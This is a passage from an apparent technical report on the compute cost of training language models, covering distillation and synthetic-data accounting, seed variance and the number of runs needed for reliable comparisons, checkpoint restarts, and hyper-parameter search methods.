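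It is less clear that a ceiling exists within the range of compute developers can afford. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and both matched its training runs well. On the straight line, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Reflection reports no sign of a plateau for Beam.

Pre-training and reinforcement learning use the same chips, so developers must divide compute between them. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off with chess models small enough for many complete runs. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A weak model gains little from practising on hard problems, so the first part of a budget is better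 used for pre-training. Whether the same percentages hold for large language models is unknown.

### Teacher models

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Beam's developers used it to merge two versions of their model, one trained for reasoning and computer tasks and the other for conversation and safety. The student generates a rollout, and one of the two versions, acting as teacher, assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The student then learns to match those probabilities.

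Reading the rollout takes the teacher one forward pass. If the student has N_S active parameters and the teacher N_T, this adds 2N_T FLOPs per token. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) counts 2N_S for generation, 2N_S for recomputing the student's probabilities and 6N_S for the update, which gives

$$F_{\text{token}} = 10N_S + 2N_T$$

A teacher of the student's size therefore adds 20% to the FLOPs, and one ten times as large triples them. Beam's second teacher adds nothing to this count because only one teacher processes each rollout, but Reflection had to train both teachers first. The teacher's pass should also take less time than generation with the same number of FLOPs, because the teacher can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

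Storing the teacher's outputs removes this pass. A teacher can write D tokens once, using 2N_T × D FLOPs, and any number of students can then train on them at 6N_S FLOPs per token. A developer who downloads the dataset spends no compute on the teacher. Stored outputs do not work when the student writes the text, as with Beam, because every rollout is new. Storing the teacher's full probabilities is also impractical at scale. Beam's vocabulary has about 152,000 entries, so at two bytes per probability, a billion tokens would fill about 300 terabytes.

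Generating a teacher's attempts and keeping only the correct ones can take more compute than training the student on them. If one attempt in four is correct and all attempts are equally long, each usable token takes 8N_T FLOPs to generate. When the teacher is the same size as the student, this is more than the 6N_S FLOPs needed to train on that token.

### Synthetic data for Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI generated training data for Olmo 3 on Frontier, a US supercomputer with AMD's MI250X chips. It used 4.9 million GPU-hours, more than three times the 1.5 million H100 hours of the final runs, to produce worked examples and pairs of better and worse answers, and to find reinforcement learning prompts that were too easy. The 7-billion-parameter model attempted each prompt eight times, and the developers removed any that it solved more than 62.5% of the time.

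*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* counts each of the two processors in an MI250X as a separate GPU, so the 4.9 million GPU hours equal about 2.4 million hours of whole chips. Each processor drew about 200 watts, compared with about 600 for an H100, so these hours can't be added directly to the H100 hours.

No single conversion is right, either. By the manufacturers' specifications, one of these processors has about a fifth of an H100's peak arithmetic speed and half its memory speed. The 4.9 million hours are therefore worth about 0.9 million H100 hours for work that arithmetic limits and 2.3 million for work that memory limits. (The paper warns that the hours are not comparable, but its summary table still adds them up to 13.2 million.)

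Energy is a better common unit. The reported carbon emissions imply that data generation used about 2,030 MWh, slightly more than the 1,947 MWh used by all the final runs combined.

### Data costs or training costs?

One could reasonably object that generating text is a data cost rather than a training cost. Nobody adds the cost of writing Wikipedia to a model's training bill, and a stored dataset can serve many models. Denain and Wu likewise count synthetic data as research and development outside the final training run.

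The objection is much weaker for rollouts. The model being trained generates them, and they become less useful as its weights change, so another developer would have to generate new ones. The same is true of a teacher's comments on a student's rollouts. Denain and Wu include post-training in the final run, which makes rollouts part of training.

Stored data is a harder case, and the right answer depends on the purpose of the estimate. Someone who wants to know the cost of repeating Olmo 3's training with its published datasets should leave data generation out. Someone who wants to know what it took to create the model in the first place should include it. The choice can change the total considerably:

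| Included in training | Beam (million GPU-hours) | Olmo 3 family (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs without generating rollouts | 4.5 | 1,848 |
| Rollouts as well | 10.3 | 1,947 |
| Synthetic data as well | not published | about 3,980 |

(Beam's figures cover only pre-training and reinforcement learning, and assume that all its chips were in use for the full four weeks.)

Rollouts more than double Beam's total but add only 5% to Olmo 3's. Synthetic data doubles Olmo 3's total. The share added by rollouts also depends on whether it is measured in FLOPs or GPU-hours. For Olmo 3 32B, generating the rollouts that Think trained on took about 0.1% as many FLOPs as pre-training, but the generation stage took 6.5% as many GPU-hours. Leaving out the rollouts would therefore hardly change a FLOP count of training, but it would change a budget for renting the chips.

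## Repeated runs: random seeds and restarts

The costs so far are for a single run. Sharir and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "each model must be trained multiple times", partly to search for good hyper-parameters and partly because every run involves chance, so their price for a BERT-style project included ten runs of each configuration. Ten runs are more than enough to detect some differences between recipes but too few to detect others. For the largest models, even two runs are usually too expensive.

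### What differs between two identical runs

The seed controls the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. In some training recipes it also controls dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step so that the model does not rely too heavily on any of them.

Training runs with the same random seed can still produce different results. Computers round each sum, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digit from a + (b + c), and chips working in parallel may add up their results in a different order each time. These tiny differences carry into every later update. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a paper on optimisers, repeated eight runs with the same nominal seed, and the losses differed by up to 0.0029.

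*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effects of starting values and data order separately, training five models of 300 million parameters for each test. The standard deviation of the final loss (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was 0.0076 when only the starting values changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure should have been about 0.0105. One small change seems to be enough to make a run turn out differently, and a second seems to add little variation. However, five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

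The cost of a repetition depends on which stage developers repeat. Repeating pre-training costs as much as the original run. Repeating only the fine-tuning costs far less, but every repetition starts from the same pre-trained model, so the results don't show how much chance affected pre-training. Testing one finished model again requires no training and shows only the noise in the test.

Scores can vary widely when the same model is tested repeatedly. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) tested each model four times. On AIME24, a short mathematics competition, the best model averaged 54.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between rounds, and the runner-up averaged 50.8%. That 3.4-point gap could easily come from noise in the test alone. On MATH, a larger set of problems, the best model's standard deviation was only 0.6 points.

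### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer trains n models with each of two recipes and compares the average scores. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, the average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has one of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% level, a difference counts as real only if it is more than 1.96 times this size, so a change with no effect passes one time in 20. For a real difference δ to pass 80% of the time, it has to exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard deviations:

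$$\delta = (1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n = 2\times 2.8^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Detecting a difference of σ therefore takes 16 runs per recipe, and detecting one of 2σ takes four. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

The formula treats σ as known, but the developer has to estimate it from the same few runs. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a guide for a field that uses the same formula, describes the exact sample size as marginally larger and recommends calculating it for groups below about 30. The correction is larger with very few runs. Four runs per recipe would detect a difference of 2σ only about 65% of the time, and reaching 80% takes six.

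The prices below are for both recipes together and are based on AI21's figure of $2,500 for a BERT-Base run and on $1.95 million for pre-training Olmo 3 32B.

| Difference sought | Runs per recipe, simple formula | Runs per recipe, exact | BERT-Base | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 16 | 17 | $85,000 | $66 million |
| 2σ | 4 | 6 | $30,000 | $23 million |

Comparing repeated runs of two configurations tests one change to the training recipe. AI21's budget of ten runs per configuration would detect a difference of about 1.3σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Three seeds per configuration, which is common in recent papers, would detect only differences of about 3σ or more.

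In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) applies the formula to a σ of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per recipe, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. Many published gains are about 2 points, and almost nobody runs a hundred seeds. Verma also applied the test to the book's earlier results and withdrew one claim, based on a single seed, that a model stored in 4-bit numbers performed as well as the 16-bit version.

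Reducing σ can be cheaper than adding runs. In Verma's experiments, σ happened to be about a third as large in the 4-bit set-up, which cut the number of seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to six or seven.

The test also assumes that scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) discuss what happens when scores don't, and show how five seeds can mislead. They compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms on a simulated running task, with five seeds each. The difference was significant under the standard test (p = 0.031), even though the two algorithms actually performed the same.

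### Repeating fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it hundreds of times. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four of the GLUE tasks. For each of the three smaller tasks, they combined 25 sets of starting values with 25 data orders. They varied the starting values of only the new final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the model's parameters.

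Even so, the scores varied widely. The standard deviation was 6.9 points on RTE, a reasoning task with 2,500 training examples, partly because some runs failed to learn anything. It was 0.28 points on SST, a sentiment task with 67,000 examples. Starting values and data order mattered about equally, and holding either one fixed barely reduced the spread.

The best RTE run scored 77.3, compared with about 70 in earlier papers that used the same model. A developer who only wants a good classifier can reasonably do many training runs and keep the best. But 77.3 is too high an estimate of BERT's ability, because the researchers chose the best run using the same 277 questions that produced the score.

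Results can vary just as much between seeds in much larger models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly improved, so they spent several weeks building five more sets of training data. They then retrained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe.

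They calculated that, for 90% power, confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. They could afford neither. At 80% power, the formula gives 8 and 30 seeds. All these numbers are very uncertain because they rest on a σ of 4.4 points estimated from three runs. Even if the scores follow a bell curve, the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 28 points. The scores may not follow one, since two runs had similar scores and the third seems to have gone wrong.

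Small costs still add up over many repetitions, as the budget of Mercier's ELECTRA replication shows:

| Stage | GPU-days per run | Configurations | Seeds | Total GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning on GLUE | 0.2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Fine-tuning cost a twenty-fifth as much per run but more in total. The six configurations appear to be the same model saved at six points, from 6% of the way through pre-training to the end.

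Fine-tuning with five seeds gave a good estimate of the fine-tuning noise, a standard deviation of 0.3 points in the finished model's average score. But there was only one pre-training run, so the 1.2-point gap to the original code could reflect either a real difference or an unlucky start. Pre-training five times and fine-tuning each result in the same way would have taken 55 GPU-days instead of 11. Mercier's test of generator sizes also used only one pre-training seed per size, so a collapse could be partly bad luck.

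### Repeating pre-training

The classic study of pre-training seeds, *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), pre-trained BERT-Base 25 times, using about 1,728 TPU-hours per run. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the list price implied by Google's early BERT runs, each run would cost about $2,600 and all 25 about $65,000.

Google's original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies on most tasks, but it beat all of them on one task and did worse than all of them on SQuAD. Sellam and colleagues suggest that both chance and small differences in the training set-up may explain this. They distinguish claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it, and only the latter need several pre-training runs.

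Some comparisons need fewer runs because they can be paired. If a researcher applies a change to each of the 25 models and compares each result with the original model, random variation from pre-training affects both scores and partly cancels. With a correlation of ρ between the two scores, the formula becomes n ≈ 16(1 − ρ)(σ/δ)², so a correlation of 0.75 would cut the number of runs to a quarter. Changes to pre-training itself rarely allow this, because the two versions have no trained model in common.

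*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent study of repeated runs for models that predict the next token. It collected ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run processed about 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, all 50 runs together took 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs, about 1% of the compute used to pre-train Olmo 3 32B.

Training was mostly stable, and models of the same size reached similar accuracy whatever their seed. But pairs of models agreed only partly on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the 50 runs ended with unusually low accuracy, and these were the only two with sudden jumps in the loss.

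Both of those runs had 410 million parameters, the largest size in the study. Two of the ten runs at this size failed, and none of the 40 smaller runs did. Ten runs are too few to estimate the true failure rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

Some evidence also suggests that larger models vary less across seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar again, while the smallest models' predictions never did. This result concerns ordinary runs, so training could still fail more often at larger sizes.

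Two 2026 papers on "pre-pretraining" show how much seeds can matter to a conclusion. This technique trains a model briefly on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before training on real text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) ran each set-up three times, mostly with models of about 154 million parameters, and in some cases the technique helped in one run and hurt in another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used single runs because of their cost, but repeated its most important configuration, with 3 billion parameters, using three seeds. The large gains appeared with all three seeds. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and it is doubtful because the ordinary models' scores differed by 1.6 points from seed to seed.

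### Repeating reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness, because the model generates its own training data. A slightly different model writes different answers and then learns from them.

Some recent results nevertheless vary very little between seeds. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent with three seeds per method and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points. Its new method beat the simpler one by 5 points on unfamiliar tasks and 21 points on familiar ones, and these gaps are convincing even with three seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, reports standard deviations of 0.5 points or less at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. In both papers, the standard deviations cover only the reinforcement learning, since every run began from an existing model.

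The formula gives very different results for these cases. The table shows how many runs per recipe are needed to detect a 2-point gain, using the exact calculation where the numbers are small.

| Training | Runs behind the estimate of σ | σ (points) | Runs per recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning BERT-large on RTE | 625 | 6.9 | about 190 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-large on SST | 225 | 0.28 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning a 35B model in Greek | 3 | 4.4 | about 77 |
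| Reinforcement learning, 35B agent | 3 per method | 0.6–1.0 | 3–6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 32B code model | 3 per setting | up to 0.5 | 3 |

No single multiplier could cover this range. The estimates from three runs could also miss an occasional failure. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that about 30% of its training runs for a computer-operating agent ended in a particular failure. At that rate, there is a 34% chance that three runs would all avoid the failure, and a developer would need nine runs to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once.

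That paper also tested how much of the variance came from the seed. It combined three batches of training data, each generated afresh by the starting model, with eight training seeds. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance, while most came from the choice of batch and from variation that neither factor explained. Someone who changes only the seed and reuses the same batch could therefore underestimate σ considerably.

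In other cases, the variation between seeds is larger than the effect being studied. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward schemes on a measure of the model's behaviour, with three seeds each. The scheme that rewarded accuracy produced results of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each run looked statistically significant on its own, so a paper with one seed could have reported a clear effect in either direction.

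### Why the largest models get one run

The 2020 premise from Sharir and colleagues is wrong for the largest models if taken literally. They assumed only two or three large runs for T5 and noted that developers can save money by doing most experiments on smaller models. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes training several large models as too expensive for most development work.

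A second run would also be poor value for a company that only wants one good model. If scores follow a bell curve, keeping the better of two runs raises the score by 0.56 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that is less than 0.3 points for twice the money. The company would probably do better to train one model for longer.

Developers still have to choose the recipe for that one run, and to compare recipes they need to know roughly how much results vary between repeated runs. They can measure this noise once and apply it to many comparisons. Khatri and colleagues ran their best reinforcement-learning recipe three times and used the spread between the fitted curves as the error margin for judging other recipes. Each run took up to 16,000 GPU-hours, so the two extra runs added about 32,000, or 8% of the project's 400,000. Running every variant three times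 would have tripled the compute used for the comparisons. The method assumes that the variants are about as noisy as the repeated recipe, which may not hold for an unstable variant. Reflection uses a simpler version of the same idea when it ignores effects of 5% or less in its small-model tests.

Another option, which takes no extra training, is to estimate how noisy a benchmark is from the variation between the last few saved copies of a single run, which every developer already has. Heineman and colleagues adopted this method after comparing that variation with the variation between seeds. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, half with different starting values and half with different data orders. Across benchmarks, variation between the saved copies accounted for 82% of the differences in noise from starting values and 86% of the differences in noise from data order.

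Verma rejects using this substitute to calculate how many seeds are needed, because the variation within one run is a different quantity from the variation between runs. The two positions are compatible. A strong correlation shows which benchmarks are noisy, but it doesn't show that the two standard deviations are equal, and the formula needs the actual value of σ. The last copies of a run also can't show whether the whole run was unlucky, since all the copies from a failed run might have similarly low scores.

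Averaging the scores of those copies also makes comparisons more reliable. Heineman and colleagues used models with 60 million parameters to predict which of two training datasets would be better for models with a billion. On the average of 30 tests, their predictions were right 68.9% of the time when they used only the final copies and 71.3% when they averaged the scores of several copies. Averaging removes only the step-to-step noise.

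The spread between seeds at the largest sizes remains unknown. The biggest set of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues list has ten models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 210 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, the ten runs took about 8.8 × 10²² FLOPs in total, less than 3% of the compute used to pre-train Beam. When two large models trained with different recipes score a point or two apart, outsiders usually cannot tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

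### Restarts

A restart repeats part of a run. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimiser's state, and when a chip or a network link fails, training goes back to the latest one. Suppose the chips pause for c hours to save a checkpoint every τ hours, a fault occurs every M hours on average, and recovery takes r hours. A fault strikes halfway between two checkpoints on average, so the share of time lost is about

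$$\frac{c}{\tau}+\frac{\tau/2+r}{M}$$

A run loses the least time when the interval between checkpoints is τ = √(2cM), where c is the time needed to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between faults. If saving takes a minute, recovery takes 20 minutes and a fault occurs every eight hours, the best interval is 31 minutes and the run loses 11% of its time. With twice as many chips, faults would occur about twice as often, so the best interval would fall to 22 minutes and the lost time would rise to 17%. Faults are another reason why doubling the number of chips does not halve the training time.

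In Beam's pre-training, a recent example with published figures, about five of the 22 days were unproductive. If those five days include the 1.7 days spent on other jobs, then crashes, restarts and other interruptions took about 3.3 days, or 490,000 GPU-hours. That is a lot of compute, but at 15% of the run's chip time it is far less than the 100% that a second seed would have added.

Jumps in the loss, known as loss spikes, can also force a restart, even when all the hardware works. Sometimes the loss recovers on its own. If it doesn't, the developers can return to a checkpoint from before the spike and continue with different data or settings, since repeating the run exactly might well produce the same spike. The random choices after that checkpoint are then different, much as if the run had a new seed. DeepSeek's automatic remedy for V4 takes little compute compared with such a restart.

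Abandoning a bad run early would save more, if developers could recognise one in time. Dodge and colleagues found that they often could in fine-tuning, where poor runs tend to fall behind early. Bad runs look harder to recognise in pre-training. In the two failed runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied, statistics of the parameters departed from the normal pattern long before accuracy fell. But those statistics did not reliably predict the final accuracy until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, and stopping then would have saved only 16% of the run.

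## Hyper-parameter search and its combinatorial cost

Developers can measure how much of a score is due to chance by repeating a run with new seeds, but to find out whether another configuration would have done better, they have to train with other hyper-parameters. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly as they vary more hyper-parameters.

### The settings of a run

Before a training run, developers choose the model's dimensions, the data and the optimiser's settings. AdamW has long been the dominant optimiser for language models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) searched over the settings below. The last column gives the best values they found for one small model.

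| Setting | What it controls | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (peak) | How far each update moves the parameters | 0.008 |
| Batch size | Sequences per update | 128 |
| Warm-up | Updates over which the learning rate climbs to its peak | 2,000 |
| Weight decay | How strongly each update shrinks the parameters | 0.1 |
| Gradient clipping | The largest gradient an update may use | 2 |
| β₁ and β₂ | How far back the optimiser averages past gradients | 0.9 and 0.98 |
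| ε | A tiny constant that prevents division by zero | 10⁻¹⁰ |

Some of these settings interact. At each update, AdamW changes a parameter w to

$$w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w$$

where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay, m a running average of the gradient and v a running average of its square. The last term contains the product ηλ, so doubling the learning rate also doubles the shrinkage. Batch size matters too, because doubling it halves the number of updates for the same number of tokens. The model then has half as many chances to move, which often calls for a higher learning rate, and a warm-up of 2,000 updates takes up twice as much of the run.

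The best hyper-parameter values also change with the size of the run. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW's learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size needed new values as the model or the dataset grew, while its other settings could stay the same.

### Grid search

The most obvious way to search is to list a few values for each setting and try every combination. If setting k has L_k values, a grid over K settings needs

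$$L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_K$$

trials. Six settings with four values each make 4⁶ = 4,096 trials, or 12,288 runs with three seeds per trial. At AI21's price of $2,500 for a BERT-Base run, that would cost $31 million. At $1.95 million for each pre-training run of Olmo 3 32B, it would cost $24 billion. A fourth seed would add 4,096 runs, but a seventh setting with four values would add almost 37,000.

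Developers use grids for only one or two settings at a time. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) describes a grid of three batch sizes and three learning rates for each of four small models, 36 runs in all. If the best value in such a small grid lies at the edge, a better one may lie just outside. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) therefore extends each grid until the lowest loss falls in its interior.

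Tuning even two settings, learning rate and batch size, takes a lot of compute when researchers want to know how the best values depend on model size and data. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports grid searches that trained 3,700 language models and took nearly a million GPU-hours, about as many as pre-training Olmo 3 32B. The best learning rate depended on both model size and the number of tokens, and the best batch size mainly on the number of tokens. Other developers can reuse these results instead of repeating the search.

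### Changing one setting at a time

Wen and colleagues avoided the full grid by varying one setting at a time and keeping the others at their best values so far. With six settings of four values each, one pass takes 19 trials, one for the starting configuration and three for the alternatives to each setting. They repeated the passes until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003.

One of their AdamW searches shows why a single pass may not be enough. The search first doubled the warm-up from 1,000 to 2,000 updates, which lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282. It then halved the batch size, which lowered the loss to 3.263. But halving the batch size also doubled the number of updates, so the warm-up returned to its original share of the run. The best warm-up for the old batch size might not have been the best for the new one.

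Tuning one hyper-parameter at a time works only if a series of single changes can reach a good configuration. It fails if two changes help only in combination. For example, raising the learning rate and lowering the weight decay together might reduce the loss, while either change alone increases it. The search would then keep the old values, although a grid search over both settings would have found the better pair.

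### Random search

Random search draws every trial independently from ranges that the developer chooses. Suppose the aim is to hit the best 5% of the space at least once. Each trial misses with probability 0.95, so n trials all miss with probability 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit,

$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

which means 59 trials. The number of settings does not appear in the formula. Whether there are two settings or twenty, a random draw lands in the best 5% of the space 5% of the time, by definition. At the prices above, 59 trials would cost about $150,000 for BERT-Base and $115 million for Olmo 3 32B.

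The guarantee covers only how a configuration ranks against others in the search ranges. If those ranges contain no good values, even the best 5% will perform badly. If the ranges are sensible, the best 5% may still include configurations much worse than the optimum.

The number of settings matters again when the search must reach a fixed level of quality. Suppose a run goes well only if every setting lies in one particular third of its range. With two settings, the good region is 1/9 of the space, and 26 random trials give a 95% chance of hitting it. With six settings, the good region is 1/729 of the space, and the same chance takes about 2,200 trials.

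The result also depends on the scale used to sample values. In one search described below, the learning rate could range from 0.000001 to 0.1, and the best value was 0.0008. Uniform sampling on a linear scale would have put only 1% of the draws below 0.001. The search used a logarithmic scale, which gives each factor of ten the same chance, so 60% of the draws fell below 0.001.

Finally, a search may try a good configuration without recognising it. Scores vary with the random seed, so a mediocre configuration with a lucky seed may score highest. Developers can rerun the leading few configurations with more seeds, but this adds to the cost.

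Despite these limits, random search usually beats a grid when there are many settings. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) explains that this happens because only a few settings matter much for any given dataset, and developers don't know in advance which ones. If only one of two settings matters, a three-by-three grid tests just three values of it, three times each, while nine random trials test nine. The 4,096-trial grid would test only four learning rates, 1,024 times each.

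Their experiments used small image classifiers. One compared a random search over 32 hyper-parameters with an earlier search in which experts had combined grids with their own judgement. Random search did equally well on four of seven datasets and better on one. It therefore did not fully replace expertise, but it needed none beyond the choice of ranges. It is also more practical on unreliable computers, because a few failed trials do no harm, whereas they would leave gaps in a grid.

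### Successive halving

All the methods so far train every configuration to the end. Successive halving saves compute by stopping the weaker ones early. It trains all the configurations briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one remains. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) gives every round the same share of the total budget, so each survivor gets twice as much training in each new round.

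Here is the budget for 64 configurations, if the winner is to finish a full run:

| Round | Configurations | Share of a full run completed by the end | Cost in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1.6% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 32 | 4.8% | 1.02 |
| 3 | 16 | 11% | 1.02 |
| 4 | 8 | 24% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 4 | 49% | 1.02 |
| 6 | 2 | 100% | 1.02 |

The search takes the equivalent of 6.1 full runs instead of 64. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments on smaller machine-learning problems, the method typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times as fast as the alternatives.

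The method assumes that early rankings predict final ones. Jamieson and Talwalkar show that this is guaranteed for two configurations once each loss is less than half the final gap between them away from its final value. If the final losses will differ by 0.02, each must be within 0.01 of its final value. The theory assumes only that the losses settle eventually, at an unknown speed, so nobody knows in advance when they will be that close. An early result therefore can't prove that a configuration is the best, or rule it out.

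In long language-model runs, the loss partway through may not show which settings will give the lowest final loss. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss falls as they do. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times during this phase, and that changing only the weight decay could make the loss fall faster at first and then level off too early. They recommend comparing only finished runs.

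In the table, half the candidates drop out after 1.6% of the run, before any of them reaches this phase. For comparison, Beam's warm-up alone took about 0.8% of its pre-training updates.

One remedy is to give every round its own complete schedule, in which the learning rate falls to its final value. The remaining configurations then have to start again in each round, which raises the total from 6.1 full runs to 10.2, still far below 64. However, the best settings for short runs differ from those for long ones. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* reports that the best learning rate falls and the best batch size rises as compute grows. The first rounds could therefore eliminate the configuration that would have performed best in a full run.

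*Hyperband* (2016) reduces the risk of discarding candidates that improve slowly at first. It runs successive halving several times, with different trade-offs between the number of candidates and the length of their first round. The extra repetitions use up part of the compute that successive halving saves.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses the results of finished trials to choose the next one. Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe the usual procedure:

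1. A statistical model, called the surrogate, learns from the trials so far. It predicts the score of any untried configuration and how uncertain that prediction is.
2. A formula called the acquisition function rates untried configurations, giving credit both for a good predicted score and for high uncertainty.
3. The developer trains the configuration with the highest rating and adds the result to the data.

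Finding the highest rating takes very little compute compared with a training run, so the method suits problems with few settings and trials that take a lot of compute. It relies on the surrogate generalising from tried configurations to untried ones. This can fail where a slightly higher learning rate makes a good run diverge, or where the surrogate is a poor match for the problem. Klein and colleagues report that one variant did well on hyper-parameter benchmarks but badly on other optimisation problems, and that most such methods have their own settings that need tuning.

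Bayesian optimisation can be slow when runs are long, because it uses the results of earlier trials to choose new ones. Klein and colleagues gave each method 100 trials per problem. Pre-training Olmo 3 32B took 44.5 days, so 100 such trials in sequence would take about 12 years. Random search can run all its trials at the same time if there are enough chips. Bayesian optimisation can also run several at once, but it then chooses them with less information and loses part of its advantage.

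### Scores as a function of the number of trials

The more configurations a researcher tries, the better the best one is likely to be. A published score therefore means little unless readers know how many trials produced it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best validation score for every number of trials up to the number actually run. (Validation data are examples kept out of training and used to choose between configurations.)

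Suppose a random search has produced B scores, sorted from the worst, X₁, to the best, X_B. The expected best score in a smaller search of n trials is approximately

$$\hat{V}_n=\sum_{i=1}^{B} X_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^{n}\right]$$

The term (i/B)ⁿ is the chance that all n draws come from the i lowest scores. Subtracting the same chance for i − 1 leaves the chance that Xᵢ is the best of the n. For four trials scoring 70, 72, 75 and 80, the formula gives 74.3 for one trial (the plain average) and 76.3 for two. The calculation needs no further training because it uses scores the search has already produced.

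The estimate is slightly too low because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging the better score in each of the six possible pairs gives 77.0 instead of 76.3. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) identified this bias and derived an unbiased version. A reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021), accepted the point but showed that the unbiased version varies more from one search to the next. With 15 to 30 trials per model, the unbiased version led to the wrong choice between two models more often than the original did. The original therefore seems better for comparing models.

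The 2019 paper's main finding is that the ranking of methods can depend on the search budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials for each of two models, logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) and a small neural network, on rating the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than about ten trials, but the neural network overtook it with more. The neural network's best score was 40.5%, compared with 39.8% for logistic regression.

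Comparing the two methods by number of trials favours the neural network, because each of its trials took 39 seconds on a GPU, while a logistic regression trial took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor. A researcher could run about 25 trials of logistic regression in the time it takes to run one of the neural network.

A second experiment measured the budget in time. It compared three ways of feeding words into a sentiment classifier:

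| Search time | Best method |
|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | Simple word vectors |
| About 6 hours to 1 day | A pre-trained language model, kept fixed |
| 10 days | The same language model, fine-tuned |

An earlier study had concluded that keeping the language model fixed was better than fine-tuning it. Dodge and colleagues found the same for the middle budget, but found that fine-tuning was better for the largest. The better method depends on the budget, so neither conclusion is wrong, but papers should state the budget behind each.

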